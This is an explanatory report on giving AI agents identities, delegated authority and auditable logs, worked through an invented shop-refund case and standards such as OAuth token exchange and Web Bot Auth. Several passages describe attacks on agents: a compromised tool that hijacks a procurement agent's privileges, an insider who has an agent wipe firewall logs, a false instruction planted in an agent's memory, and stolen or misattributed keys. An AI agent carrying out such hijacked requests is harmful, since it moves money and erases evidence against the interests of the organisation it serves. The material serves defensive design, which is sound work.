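# Identity, reputation and behavioural profiles for AI agents, and telling human from AI actions in shared workflows

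## What identity, reputation and a behavioural profile mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions with limited human supervision. It can buy a ticket, change code or pay a customer, whereas a chatbot returns text. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, add that an agent, unlike ordinary software, can work from instructions that leave much of the task unspecified.

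Agents now do this work inside systems built for people, using the same accounts, code repositories and approval chains as the staff around them. Services often log an agent's requests in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common standard for online login. Agent identity addresses this by giving each agent its own name and linking its actions to a person or organisation. Reputation and behavioural profiles build on that identity by collecting what an agent has done, so that others can judge whether to rely on it.

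Only 21.9% of organisations have taken the first step of treating agents as identities in their own right, according to industry figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). The rest run them on shared keys or staff logins. Official guidance is also at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which consists largely of questions to industry. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST is still taking comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper had "AI". The description of an agent has otherwise hardly changed.

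### The refund example

The following case is an invention, down to its names, times and amounts.

Maria works for an online shop and has an assistant agent handle refund claims. The assistant sends the details of each claim to a fraud-check agent, which a contractor runs on its own servers. If the fraud-check agent rates a claim as low risk, the assistant pays refunds of up to 1,000 euros by itself. Larger refunds need approval from Maria's manager, Tomas, who gives it by pressing a button in a message. One morning a customer claims 4,800 euros for a delivery that he says never arrived. The fraud-check agent rates the claim as low risk, Tomas presses the button and the assistant pays. Two weeks later the shop learns that the delivery had arrived.

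An *actor* is any person or AI agent that takes a step in a workflow. On the shop's side that morning, the actors were the assistant, the fraud-check agent and Tomas. Maria had acted earlier, when she handed the work over. A *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Maria is the assistant's principal, and the shop is the fraud-check agent's. An *operator* is the party that runs an agent and can change or stop it. The shop operates the assistant, and the contractor operates the fraud-check agent.

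An agent's principal and operator can want different things. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer who sets up a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue, through instructions that the buyer never sees. A record that named only the buyer would omit the developer, who caused the problem and could fix it.

Lawyers use "agent" and "principal" in an older sense. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), a law review article, gives both the computing and the legal definition. In computing, a rational agent chooses the action expected to score best on its performance measure. In the common law, agency is a relationship by consent in which one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Maria's assistant is an agent only in the computing sense, because it is not a person and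 cannot legally consent.

### Who it is, what it may do, and how well it does it

An *identifier* is a name or number that singles out one agent. The *Glossary* for NIST's digital identity guidelines adds the condition that nobody may assign the same identifier to anything else within a given context. The username "maria" breaks that condition once the assistant starts using it, because it then refers to both a woman and a program.

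A *credential* is data that an agent presents to prove its identity or permissions. A typical credential is a signed token, a short piece of data with a cryptographic signature that lets the receiver check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it.

*Authentication* means proving who one is, but in practice it proves less than that. Under the NIST definition, a claimant proves possession and control of something tied to an account, such as a password or a cryptographic key. An AI assistant that holds Maria's password passes this test. The guidelines hardly cover this case, because they limit "subject" to natural persons and treat a login as an interaction between a person and a system.

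NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Fisher and Galluzzo, describes how quickly people have taken to sharing their passwords with agents. It warns that this leaves gaps in accountability wherever a party must not be able to deny a transaction later, as with payments or health records. An agent *impersonates* a person when it acts under that person's login, so that the record shows only the person. In *delegation*, the principal grants the agent limited authority, and the record shows both of them.

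*Authorisation* concerns what an actor may do. According to South, the receiving service must decide whether this agent may take this action, for this party, at this time, and authentication establishes only who the agent is. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on access rules for agents, therefore requires two checks before every action, one of the agent's own identity and one of the delegated authority it holds at the moment of the request.

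*Attribution* means establishing which actor took a given step. *Accountability* is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to answer for an action and bear its consequences. Settling attribution does not settle accountability. Everyone may agree that the assistant sent the money while the shop and the contractor still dispute who covers the 4,800 euros. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security research, treats it as an open question whether an agent's action should be attributed to the human operator, the individual agent or a short-lived identity that exists for one task, and notes that the answer often differs between fields.

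Two further terms concern how well an agent does its job. A *behavioural profile* is a dated set of measurements of what an agent has done, by type of task and by version. A *reputation score* is a summary of an agent's history that others use to decide whether to rely on it. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that in September, version 5.1 of the fraud-check agent rated 1,900 claims below 200 euros and got 12 wrong, and rated 6 claims above 1,000 euros and got 2 wrong. A score based on all 1,906 claims would be 99.3% correct. The profile would list the large claims separately, with 2 errors in 6. That is too few cases to support a firm error rate, but enough to make a manager check a 4,800-euro claim more carefully.

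Otsuka and colleagues define AI identity as the continuing relationship between what an agent is declared to be and what observers see it do. They include behaviour because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. This reasoning is sound, but with such a wide definition, "we have identified the agent" could mean either that we know its name or that we have grounds to trust it. An agent whose name we know can still do a good deal of harm if we have no grounds to trust it.

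### A known agent can still do harm

In May 2026 six national cyber agencies from five countries published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It includes a scenario similar to the refund case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses carefully worded requests to change contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy", a trusted program that uses its powers on behalf of someone who has no right to them. Every step runs under the agent's genuine identity, so the logs look legitimate and the organisation discovers the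 attack late.

The guidance also describes a simpler case, in which a company lets an agent install software patches and gives it write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the request came from someone outside the privileged IT group. In another scenario, the system keeps relying on an old permission decision instead of checking each request, and an attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

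The agencies constructed these scenarios to explain a mechanism, so they do not show how often it happens. Authentication worked each time, and what failed was the check on whose request the agent was carrying out, or on whether its authority still held. The refund case is harder, because both checks would have passed. The shop's own assistant acted for Maria with the approval it needed, and the payment was still a mistake.

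### Two records of the same refund

The way the shop keeps its records determines what it can find out afterwards. In the first invented log, everything appears under Maria's account, including the result of Tomas's click, which the system records under the session that requested it.

| Time | Account | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | maria | open claim 7731, 4,800 euros |
| 09:14:09 | maria | fraud check: low risk |
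| 09:14:15 | maria | manager approval: yes |
| 09:14:16 | maria | pay 4,800 euros |

The second log, also invented, covers the same fourteen seconds.

| Time | Actor | Acting for | Authority | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | refund assistant, version 2.3 (operator: the shop) | Maria | grant 118: prepare refunds; pay up to 1,000 euros, above that only with a manager's approval | open claim 7731, request fraud check |
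| 09:14:09 | fraud-check agent, version 5.1 (operator: the contractor) | the shop | service contract: rate claims, no payments | return "low risk" |
| 09:14:11 | refund assistant, version 2.3 | Maria | grant 118 | propose refund of 4,800 euros |
| 09:14:15 | Tomas, own login | the shop | manager, refunds above 1,000 euros | approve |
| 09:14:16 | refund assistant, version 2.3 | Maria | grant 118 and Tomas's approval | pay 4,800 euros |

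The first log is consistent with at least four explanations. Maria may have handled the claim herself. The assistant may have handled it, with a real approval from Tomas. The assistant may have filled in the approval field without Tomas seeing the claim. Or a stranger with Maria's password may have done all of it. An investigator would have to start with Maria, even though she may not have been at her desk. To distinguish between these explanations, a record has to contain the answers to the following questions.

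- Which agent acted, and in which version? The contractor may have replaced version 5.1 by the time anyone looks, and tests on its successor would then be tests of a different system. The operator's name belongs here as well, since only the operator can change the agent.
- For whom did it act? The two agents in the refund case had different principals.
- With what authority? The investigator needs the terms of the grant, and needs to know whether it was still in force at 09:14:16.
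- Who proposed the action? Tomas judged the claim from what the assistant put in front of him.
- Who approved it?
- Who executed it? The system that sends the money may be a different one from the system that suggested sending it.

South asks for logs that record who authorised an action and which agent instance performed it, the main items on this list. The list should also include the proposer separately, because a sound approval depends on the information it is based on.

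Specialists disagree about how much new machinery such a log requires. NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo think most of the problems with agents are ones identity management has had for decades, and that existing standards are the place to begin. Otsuka and colleagues think extending systems made for humans cannot solve these problems, and want a design from first principles. The NIST view looks right for most of the refund log. South finds that current frameworks work well when an agent stays within one organisation's systems, which is the case for four of the five rows. The contractor's row is the hard one because the shop cannot see into the servers that produced it.

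### Why it matters whether a person or an AI acted

The first practical difference is that an agent is harder to question afterwards than a person. Tomas can be wrong or evasive about what he saw on his screen, but he was there and can describe it. An agent often keeps no memory between sessions, and a second run on the same claim may give a different result. If someone asks the fraud-check agent two weeks later why it chose "low risk", its answer is therefore weak evidence. If the shop wants to know what information the agent had, someone has to save it when the agent makes the decision.

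The remedy also depends on the cause. If Maria misread the delivery record, she needs training. If the assistant could pay out sums it should not have been able to, the shop has to narrow its permissions. If the fraud-check model misses large false claims, the contractor has to correct or replace it.

The shop also requires a manager to decide on large refunds. The entry "manager approval: yes" in the first log could be just text from the assistant. The second log has Tomas's own login, so he did click, four seconds after the proposal. NIST warns that agents which ask too often teach people to click "allow" by reflex, and that human approval then undermines the accountability it was supposed to provide. Four seconds doesn't prove that Tomas clicked by reflex, but it is a reason to ask him what he read. In a related request to NIST, two industry coalitions called for a "clear differentiation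 between human intent and agent execution", according to Kotz in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

The distinction also determines who is held responsible, because nobody can sue or punish an agent as they could a person. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points out that an agent cannot pay a fine or damages or appear in court, and courts will probably not treat it as a legal person. The shop can switch the assistant off or remove its permissions, which may prevent another false refund but does not recover the 4,800 euros.

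Some scholars argue that sufficiently capable future agents should have legal rights, as Chan and colleagues note, but courts can attribute an agent's conduct without settling that debate. Gervais and Nay, in a paper summarised by the law firm Jones Walker, separate an AI system's legal status from the attribution of its conduct, which may go to developers, deployers, integrators or users whether or not the system is a person. A US statute on electronic contracts already works this way. Under the statute, as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), a contract may not be denied legal effect because an electronic agent took part in it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The statute leaves courts to decide when that is so.

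The record therefore has to lead to a human who can answer for the agent's actions. Chan and colleagues compare this with licence plates and vehicle registries, which connect a car to a driver, and suggest that each agent should have at least one such person. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it when a court or an injured party has good cause. Identifying this person doesn't settle how to divide the blame when people and AI have acted together. The manager who reviews an agent's actions and the company may share responsibility with the employee who uses it, as Tomas and the shop might in the refund case.

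## Deciding what counts as one agent and giving it an identity

The second refund log names a "fraud-check agent, version 5.1". Someone has to decide what that name covers before giving the agent an identity. An agent consists of a model, its operator's instructions, the tools it can call, a memory, and a running copy of all this, known as an *instance*. The contractor can change any of these without changing the rest. If it switches to a cheaper model, the shop may still see the same name in its log.

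Sometimes very little of what makes an agent distinctive is in the model. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so a separate program inserts relevant memories and a written description of Ada, including eleven values, into every session. Ada's makers did not alter the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. An identifier for the model would therefore not distinguish Ada from other agents built on it.

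### Model, system, instance or session

An identifier can refer to any of four things. The examples in the table are invented.

| Identifier for | Refund example | What an investigator learns | What a counterparty learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model | the model that the contractor rents | which weights produced the output, and which other operators may have the same fault | test results for the model, without the contractor's instructions and tools |
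| the deployed system | fraud-check agent, version 5.1 | the operator, the instructions and tools in force, and the other claims this version rated | whom to contact, and how this version has done so far |
| the instance | copy 3 of 8 on the contractor's servers | what this copy held in memory, and whether the fault affects one copy or all eight | whether it has dealt with this copy before |
| the session | the check on claim 7731 | the inputs and steps behind one result | a reference number for a complaint |

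Suppose an attacker put a false instruction into the memory of copy 3. Tests on version 5.1 would show no fault, and the problem could be traced only through the instance number. If the contractor had instead written a bad instruction into version 5.1, finding the other misjudged claims would require the system identifier. Logging all four identifiers adds a few characters to each row.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for such identifiers, proposes an ID for every instance. An instance here means one user and one history of interaction, such as a single chat, which is closer to a session in the table above. The IDs are modelled on aircraft tail numbers, which people can use to look up the maintenance record of one particular Boeing 747 and what is known about all 747s. Each ID contains a unique string and a set of *attributes*, which can include past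 incidents, certifications or a system card (the developer's description of a system and its test results). One part of the string identifies the system and the other identifies the instance, so an operator does not have to choose between them.

Existing labels provide less information about which agent is acting. An API token, the string a program uses to access an online service, usually identifies a user or a device at that service only, so it can't be used to recognise the same agent at a second service. A user account distinguishes Maria's activity from Tomas's, but not between two assistants that work for Maria.

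The 2024 proposal also links an agent's ID to the IDs of any agents it creates. Chan and colleagues describe a user whose agent starts several others, perhaps at different AI companies, and has them make scam phone calls. If the phone company stores each caller's ID, the police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues note that the IDs might only save time, since the police could also trace network addresses. They add that the scammer could choose a company that issues no IDs, unless the phone company requires one.

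### When a change needs a new version and when a new identity

Chan and colleagues treat a system with a different model behind it as a different system, which needs its own system identifier. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) instead starts from the user's perspective. Users will still treat a personal assistant as the same assistant if it moves from a laptop to a server and changes models. The paper therefore bases the agent's continuity on its identity record, memory and program code, and treats the model as replaceable.

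The two views conflict only if one name has to do two jobs. A new model changes which tests apply to the agent, but not who answers for it. A workable rule therefore separates the two:

- The operator issues a new *version* whenever it changes something that could alter what the agent does, such as the model, the instructions, the tools or the rules for what goes into memory.
- It issues a new *instance number* whenever another copy starts to run.
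- The agent gets a new *identity* when the old name would lead to the wrong party or to more than one agent, and the new record keeps a link to the old one.

The table applies this rule to the fraud-check agent.

| Change | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor replaces the model or trains it further on refund claims | new version | Earlier tests measured a different system |
| The contractor reloads a saved copy after a crash | nothing new | Its earlier incidents and memory still bear on what it does |
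| A copy continues separately from the same starting point | new instance number, linked to the first | The two no longer affect each other |
| The contractor merges the agent with a credit-scoring agent | new identity, linked to both | Either part may go on running alone |
| Another firm buys the agent | new identity, linked to the old | The old operator can no longer change or stop it |
| The agent stores a note after each claim | nothing new, but a saved copy of the memory for each large refund | A version for every note would tell nobody anything |

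The treatment of reloaded, branched and merged agents follows Chan and colleagues, who suggest keeping the ID of a reloaded instance only tentatively. They also point out that users can avoid the links by pasting the history of an old session into a new one, or by building their own system from two rented instances, and that the company running them would not notice.

When an agent's version changes, its users need to know how far they can still rely on the old version's record. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) offers a way to measure this. Even an unchanged agent varies between runs, so the method first runs it twice and records the difference. A change of model counts as *identity drift* only if it produces a larger difference than that. In an invented example, two runs of version 5.1 disagree on 4 of 200 old claims, while versions 5.1 and 5.2 disagree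 on 19. The new model has changed the agent's judgement, so the shop should rely less on what it knew about 5.1. The contractor should issue a new version number even if the test finds no drift, because 200 claims cannot cover everything the agent will meet.

However, behaviour cannot replace the identifier, because a stolen copy of the fraud-check agent would behave exactly like the original. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests whether agents keep to their declared character and commitments, and explicitly distinguishes this from proving that two runs belong to the same party.

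The register also has to state who may approve a successor, which *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* includes in its definition of the agent. If every engineer at the contractor can publish a version 5.2 under the established name, anyone who steals one engineer's login can do the same.

### From registration to revocation

Once the contractor has settled what the name covers, issuing the identity takes six steps. The details are again invented.

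1. The contractor registers the agent. The entry contains its name and version, the operator, a contact who can stop it, and the person who may approve a new version.
2. The agent's server creates a *key pair*. It signs messages with the private key, which stays on the server, and anyone can check those signatures with the public key.
3. An issuer has the server sign a random message, which shows that it holds the private key. The issuer then signs a credential stating that this public key belongs to the fraud-check agent for the next 24 hours.
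4. When the agent contacts the shop, the shop checks the issuer's signature and the expiry time, and has the agent sign a fresh message of its own. If the shop left out the fresh message, a thief could get in with a copy of the credential alone.
5. The contractor *rotates* the key at regular intervals. It publishes a new key next to the old one, waits until its partners have picked it up, and removes the old one.
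6. If someone steals the key or the contractor retires the agent, the issuer *revokes* the credential by putting it on a list of withdrawn ones.

Revocation takes effect only when the shop next checks the list, so if it checks once a day, a thief may have up to a day to use a stolen credential. Credentials that expire after an hour limit the damage even if nobody notices the theft, but the issuer must then be reachable at all hours to renew them.

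Chan and colleagues name three attacks that these steps have to prevent. An attacker may alter an ID on its way to the recipient, make up an ID and attribute it to a reputable issuer, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against the first attack, and the issuer's signature protects against the second. Protecting against the third requires a link between the ID and each thing the agent sends, which is why the shop asks for a fresh signature. No signature can reveal whether the issuer recorded something false, such as the wrong version number.

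### Workload identities and decentralised identifiers

Companies have long had to identify programs to one another inside their own data centres. SPIFFE, an industry standard for this, gives each *workload*, meaning a running piece of software, a cryptographic credential based on where it runs. The contractor could use it today to tell copy 3 from copy 4. But Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that SPIFFE establishes which machine or container is running, not which model weights are running inside it. If the model were changed overnight, the same container would receive the same kind of credential as before.

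A *decentralised identifier* (DID) is meant for parties that share no data centre and no administrator. In the form that Ramil and colleagues use, the agent creates a key pair and derives its identifier from the public key. Anyone can use the identifier to find a short document listing the agent's public keys and contact points, then check that the agent controls the matching private key, without relying on a company to issue names. A DID alone does not reliably show who is behind it. To show this, the agent presents *verifiable credentials*, which are signed statements from others, such as an auditor's confirmation of who owns it.

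Ramil and colleagues prefer DIDs because people can quickly copy and retire agents across platforms that do not trust each other. They also claim that only such self-made identifiers can meet their uniqueness requirement, which seems too strong because domain names come from registrars and are unique across the internet. Domain names also survive a change of key more easily, since an identifier derived from a key needs a further record to connect it to the next key.

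### What a signed web request proves

Web Bot Auth is for agents that visit websites whose operators have no prior arrangement with the agent's operator. Sites now recognise automated visitors mostly by network address or by the name the software gives. Anyone can copy the name, and an agent on rented cloud servers shares its network addresses with other customers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the protocol, in which the agent signs its requests and includes in each one a web address where the site can find the public key.

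Meunier (2025) announced the first drafts in May of that year to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet and lets anyone submit a draft. In its notice on an earlier draft, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, the IETF states that it does not endorse the draft and that the draft has no formal standing. An IETF working group later adopted the proposal and published it as its own draft in September 2026. The group intends this draft to become a standard, but it is still work in progress and expires on 5 March 2027.

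Suppose the fraud-check agent requested the delivery record from the parcel carrier's website before rating claim 7731. The request is invented, but its parts follow the draft.

| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Action and page | fetch the delivery record for the parcel in claim 7731 |
| Site | the carrier's tracking site |
| Key address | a page on the contractor's domain that lists its public keys |
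| Key number | a fingerprint of one of those keys |
| Created and expires | 09:14:05 and 09:15:05 |
| Tag | web-bot-auth |
| Signature | computed over all of the above |

The carrier fetches the list of keys from the address, or uses a copy saved from an earlier visit, and picks the key with the right fingerprint. It checks the signature and the expiry time. If both are valid, the carrier knows that someone who holds a key published at the contractor's address signed a request for this record. It can then recognise the visitor next time, limit its requests, or block it.

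Two weeks later the carrier's log could help the shop, because it would show that the agent had asked about the delivery. The signature would not show what the carrier answered, or that version 5.1 had asked, since any program with the key could have signed the request. Meunier and Major add that a valid signature is no evidence of who operates an agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone has authorised the request. They leave delegation to other specifications, so the carrier could not tell that the agent was working for the shop.

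How much the signature proves also depends on what it covers. The draft lets an agent sign little more than the name of the site. Anyone who intercepts such a request can reuse the signature for any other page on that site until the signature expires, and the recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. The standard signed parts leave out the body of the message, where the amount of a payment would appear. An agent that sends payments must therefore also sign a digest of the body, which is a short code computed from its content. Otherwise someone could change 480 euros to 4,800 without invalidating the signature.

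The carrier can also misattribute requests if it files keys by fingerprint alone. An attacker first visits under his own web address, so that the carrier stores his key, and then sends a request under the contractor's address. The carrier finds the stored key, verifies the signature, and logs the request as the contractor's. The contractor would never find out, because nobody fetched its list of keys. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to store each key together with the address it came from.

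A carrier cannot tell from an unsigned request whether a person or a program sent it. If the carrier cannot reach the key address, it should record the request as unverified, separately from requests whose signatures failed the check.

### Who keeps the register

Someone has to keep a list of which agent belongs to whom. If a firm registers its own agents, as the contractor does, it knows each agent's current version and can stop the agent at once. Outsiders have to rely on the firm's account of both. The contractor would also hold the evidence in a dispute over its own mistake.

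A platform can apply the same rules to agents from many firms, and Microsoft offers one called Entra Agent ID. Problems arise when an agent leaves the platform. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes the architecture of Agentverse, a platform for agents, and treats proving an Agentverse agent's identity, abilities and reputation on Amazon's cloud as an unsolved problem.

A state can link an agent to a person or company whose legal identity it already knows, as Estonia is trying to do. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) reports that an advisory board agreed on 17 June 2026 to go ahead with "AI ID codes", and that Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed the plan. An owner could, for example, limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a payment or acting up to a set sum, without giving it access to all their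 accounts. The government gave no starting date.

Some newspapers took this to mean legal rights for AI agents. Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, a personal account of the public debate, rejects that reading and describes a modest extension of Estonia's existing identity and delegation systems. In September, ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* reported that agents would get no personal identification code but could act for a person in government portals, and that person would remain responsible. The plan is still in preparation, and it now looks more like a register of permissions than a register of agents. That may be enough to find the responsible person, but if someone uses two agents, each permission record will have to name the agent so that an investigator can tell which one filed a false declaration.

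An open blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement, so no single company can alter or close it. Anyone can register on it, under a pseudonym if they like, including people who intend to cheat. The ledger preserves what people entered, but it doesn't show that those entries are true.

For the refund case, the contractor's own register would be enough, provided the shop receives and keeps a signed copy of each entry. Whoever runs a register also holds data that could be misused. In their 2024 proposal, Chan and colleagues warn that others could track a long-lived ID across services, much as advertisers track people with cookies, and then try to influence the agent's purchases or its user's vote. They therefore recommend limited trials, especially for large payments and for agents that contact people, and would still let agents without an ID use services. In their later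 paper on infrastructure, they leave open whether strangers who know an agent's ID should be able to contact it.

### How agent identities fail

The most common failure is a shared key. A developer sets up a second agent and reuses the first one's key because it is quicker, and then nobody can tell the two agents' actions apart. Meunier and Major advise separate keys and key lists for any two agents that their operator wants to distinguish. Two signs suggest that agents are sharing a key: it signs unrelated kinds of work, such as fraud checks and marketing emails, or the operator withdraws it because of one agent and a different one stops working.

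With a *copied credential*, the second user is an intruder. The log may show the agent at work in two places at once, or the same supposedly one-time number in two requests. The Web Bot Auth draft provides no way to revoke a key, so the contractor can only remove the stolen key from its list and wait until every site has fetched the list again. In the draft's example, sites may keep their copy of the list for a day. Short signature lifetimes help against someone who has captured a single signature, but a thief with the private key can keep making new ones during that day. Chan and colleagues worry that the innocent party may lack the money or expertise to show that somebody misused the ID, and they advise investigators never to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

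An *orphaned agent* keeps working after the person responsible for it has left or the project has ended. Its credential may renew automatically, so nothing looks wrong. The signs are that messages to its registered contact bounce or nobody can say what the agent is for. It helps to require a person to confirm the agent's registry entry at each renewal, and to let the credential lapse if nobody does.

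The last failure is an *identifier that stays the same when the model changes*. The log still shows version 5.1 while a different model does the work. The operator may not intend to deceive anyone. Chan and colleagues noted in April 2024 that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card since the first release. The shop might notice that the agent answers faster or slower than before, refuses more requests, or rates old claims differently. None of these signs proves that the model changed. A busy server, for example, also slows an agent down.

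### The ABCD framework

Ramil and colleagues designed their four-layer ABCD framework largely to catch this kind of swap. The *algorithmic* layer records a hash of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The *behavioural* layer contains measurements such as response time and refusal rate. The *cryptographic* layer is a DID with its keys, and the *delegation* layer records who the human owner is and what they have allowed. A blockchain stores the identifiers, public keys and hashes.

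The first proof concerns the swap. Let *b* be an agent's normal value on some measure, *m* the value an observer now finds, and *t* a tolerance. The framework raises an alarm if |*m* − *b*| > *t*. In the paper's example, a trading agent normally answers in 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 15, and the tolerance is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. The observer finds a response time of 280 milliseconds, which differs from normal by 80, so the owner gets an alert. A swap that slowed the agent by only 30 milliseconds would not have triggered one.

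The theorem states that the framework detects every swap that shifts at least one measured value beyond its tolerance, which follows almost directly from the definition of the alarm. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that whether a swap meets this condition is an empirical question, and they defend the theorem as conditional rather than circular. They report no experiment on how many real swaps meet the condition or how often an honest agent sets off the alarm, both of which a user would want to know. A dishonest operator can choose a replacement that is as fast as the original, and has good reason to do so.

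The hash gives less protection than Ramil and colleagues suggest. They write that it ties the identity directly to the code and removes the need to rely on third parties. But the operator keeps the weights secret, and the framework does not use the special hardware that could confirm what a server is running. They also explain that nobody can check the hash again once the agent is in use, so it shows only which weights the operator declared at registration. The behavioural layer has a similar weakness if the agent signs its own measurements, because a dishonest operator can sign false ones. In the refund case, the shop would have to take the measurements instead.

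Ramil and colleagues present a second theorem as establishing "Sybil and impersonation resistance", but the proof covers only impersonation. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities that appear to be independent. The proof shows that an attacker who lacks an agent's private key has a negligible chance of passing as that agent, provided that nobody can forge signatures and no two agents share an identifier. This result is sound, but it is true of digital signatures in general and does not apply once someone has stolen the key. The framework's only defence against mass registration is the fee for each blockchain entry. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge this, but elsewhere in the paper they assume that attackers can register valid identifiers at negligible cost, in which case the fee would not stop them.

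According to the third theorem, the blockchain carries out an action only if the owner has allowed it and the permission has not expired or been revoked, as long as fewer than a third of the computers that keep the ledger are faulty or dishonest. A revocation takes time to become final, so the framework delays large transactions. In the example, the delay is 64 blocks of 12 seconds each, about 13 minutes, and a revocation needs 20 blocks. The proof treats any revocation within the 64 blocks as early enough, but one made after 50 blocks would become final only after 70. The owner therefore has 44 blocks, or just under nine minutes, to notice a problem and revoke the permission. That would not have helped Tomas, who approved a refund in four seconds and heard of the mistake two weeks later.

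## Tying the agent to the person or organisation it acts for

An agent's identifier shows the shop which program sent a request, but not whether anyone authorised it. Maria can authorise the assistant by lending it her password or by delegating, and the choice affects both the names in the log and the shop's control over the assistant. With her password, the assistant can do everything she can, including reading her payslips, and the shop cannot stop it without locking her out as well. If she delegates, the shop can withdraw the assistant's access while she carries on working.

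In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, technology chief of KloudStax, gives a rule for when an agent's requests must identify a person. An agent that works for the business, such as one that sorts support tickets, runs under its own identity alone. An agent that works for one person also includes that person's identity with each request, and may do only what both it and the person are allowed to do. The refund assistant falls between the two. The claims are the shop's business, but the assistant pays them within limits that the shop set for Maria, so its requests should carry her name.

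### Token exchange, field by field

OAuth 2.0 is the standard that lets a calendar app read someone's appointments without knowing their password. The person agrees, a login server issues a token, and the app presents the token to the calendar service. Otsuka and colleagues point out that OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from one program to one service. Agents can work when nobody is present, and they call other agents. Otsuka and colleagues argue that, unless OAuth changes, operators must either let agents impersonate users or give them static keys that allow far too much access.

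Extensions to OAuth already deal with much of this. One of them, CIBA, lets a program ask for permission on one device while the person approves on another, as Tomas does with the button in his message. Another is *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which the IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693. A program hands in tokens that it already has and receives a new one for a particular purpose. To act for Maria, the assistant sends these fields to the shop's login server (all values in this section's examples are invented):

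| Field | Purpose | What the assistant sends |
|---|---|---|
| grant_type | marks the request as a token exchange | the standard's fixed value |
| subject_token | represents the party whose authority the program wants to use | the token from Maria's login that morning |
| actor_token | represents the party that will act | the assistant's own credential |
| audience | names the service that will receive the new token | the refund system |
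| scope | lists what the new token should allow | read claims, prepare refunds, pay up to 1,000 euros |

Further fields state the format of each token. The server checks both tokens against its own rules, chooses an expiry time and signs the token that the assistant will carry:

```
{
  "iss":   "shop-login-server",
  "sub":   "maria",
  "act":   { "sub": "refund-assistant-2.3" },
  "aud":   "refund-system",
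  "scope": "claims:read refunds:prepare refunds:pay-to-1000",
  "iat":   "09:14:00",
  "exp":   "09:24:00",
  "grant": "118"
}
```

The issuer ("iss") is the server that signed the token. The subject ("sub") is Maria, and the actor ("act") is the assistant. The audience ("aud") is the only service that should accept the token, so the payroll system would reject it. The times of issue ("iat") and expiry ("exp") are stored in a real token as seconds since 1970. The last field is the shop's own addition, and it lets an investigator look up the terms Maria agreed to.

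The actor token is optional in the standard. If the assistant leaves it out, the server can issue a token that contains Maria's name and no actor, which lets the assistant impersonate her without breaking the standard. The shop should therefore set its server to refuse requests from agents that don't include an actor token. Maria's login token can also contain a field called "may_act", which names the programs that may act for her, so the server can reject any other program that obtains her token.

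Scopes are short labels that express amounts poorly. NIST mentions a newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows more detailed permissions. With it, the server could issue a second token after Tomas's click, valid for one minute and for one payment of 4,800 euros on claim 7731. The token exchange standard has no field for an approver, so the shop would have to add Tomas's name itself.

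Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it until it expires. To prevent this, NIST recommends a protocol called DPoP, which ties the token to the assistant's private key so that a thief who has only the token cannot use it.

### The fraud-check agent as a second hop

The fraud-check agent has to read the claim file before it can rate the claim. The assistant could forward its own token, but that token can also pay refunds. A safer way takes two exchanges. The assistant first obtains a token meant only for the fraud-check agent. The fraud-check agent then presents that token to the shop's login server as the subject token, with its own credential as the actor token, and receives this:

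```
{
  "iss":   "shop-login-server",
  "sub":   "maria",
  "act":   {
    "sub": "fraud-check-agent-5.1",
    "act": { "sub": "refund-assistant-2.3" }
  },
  "aud":   "refund-system",
  "scope": "claims:read:7731",
  "iat":   "09:14:04",
  "exp":   "09:15:04",
  "grant": "118"
}
```

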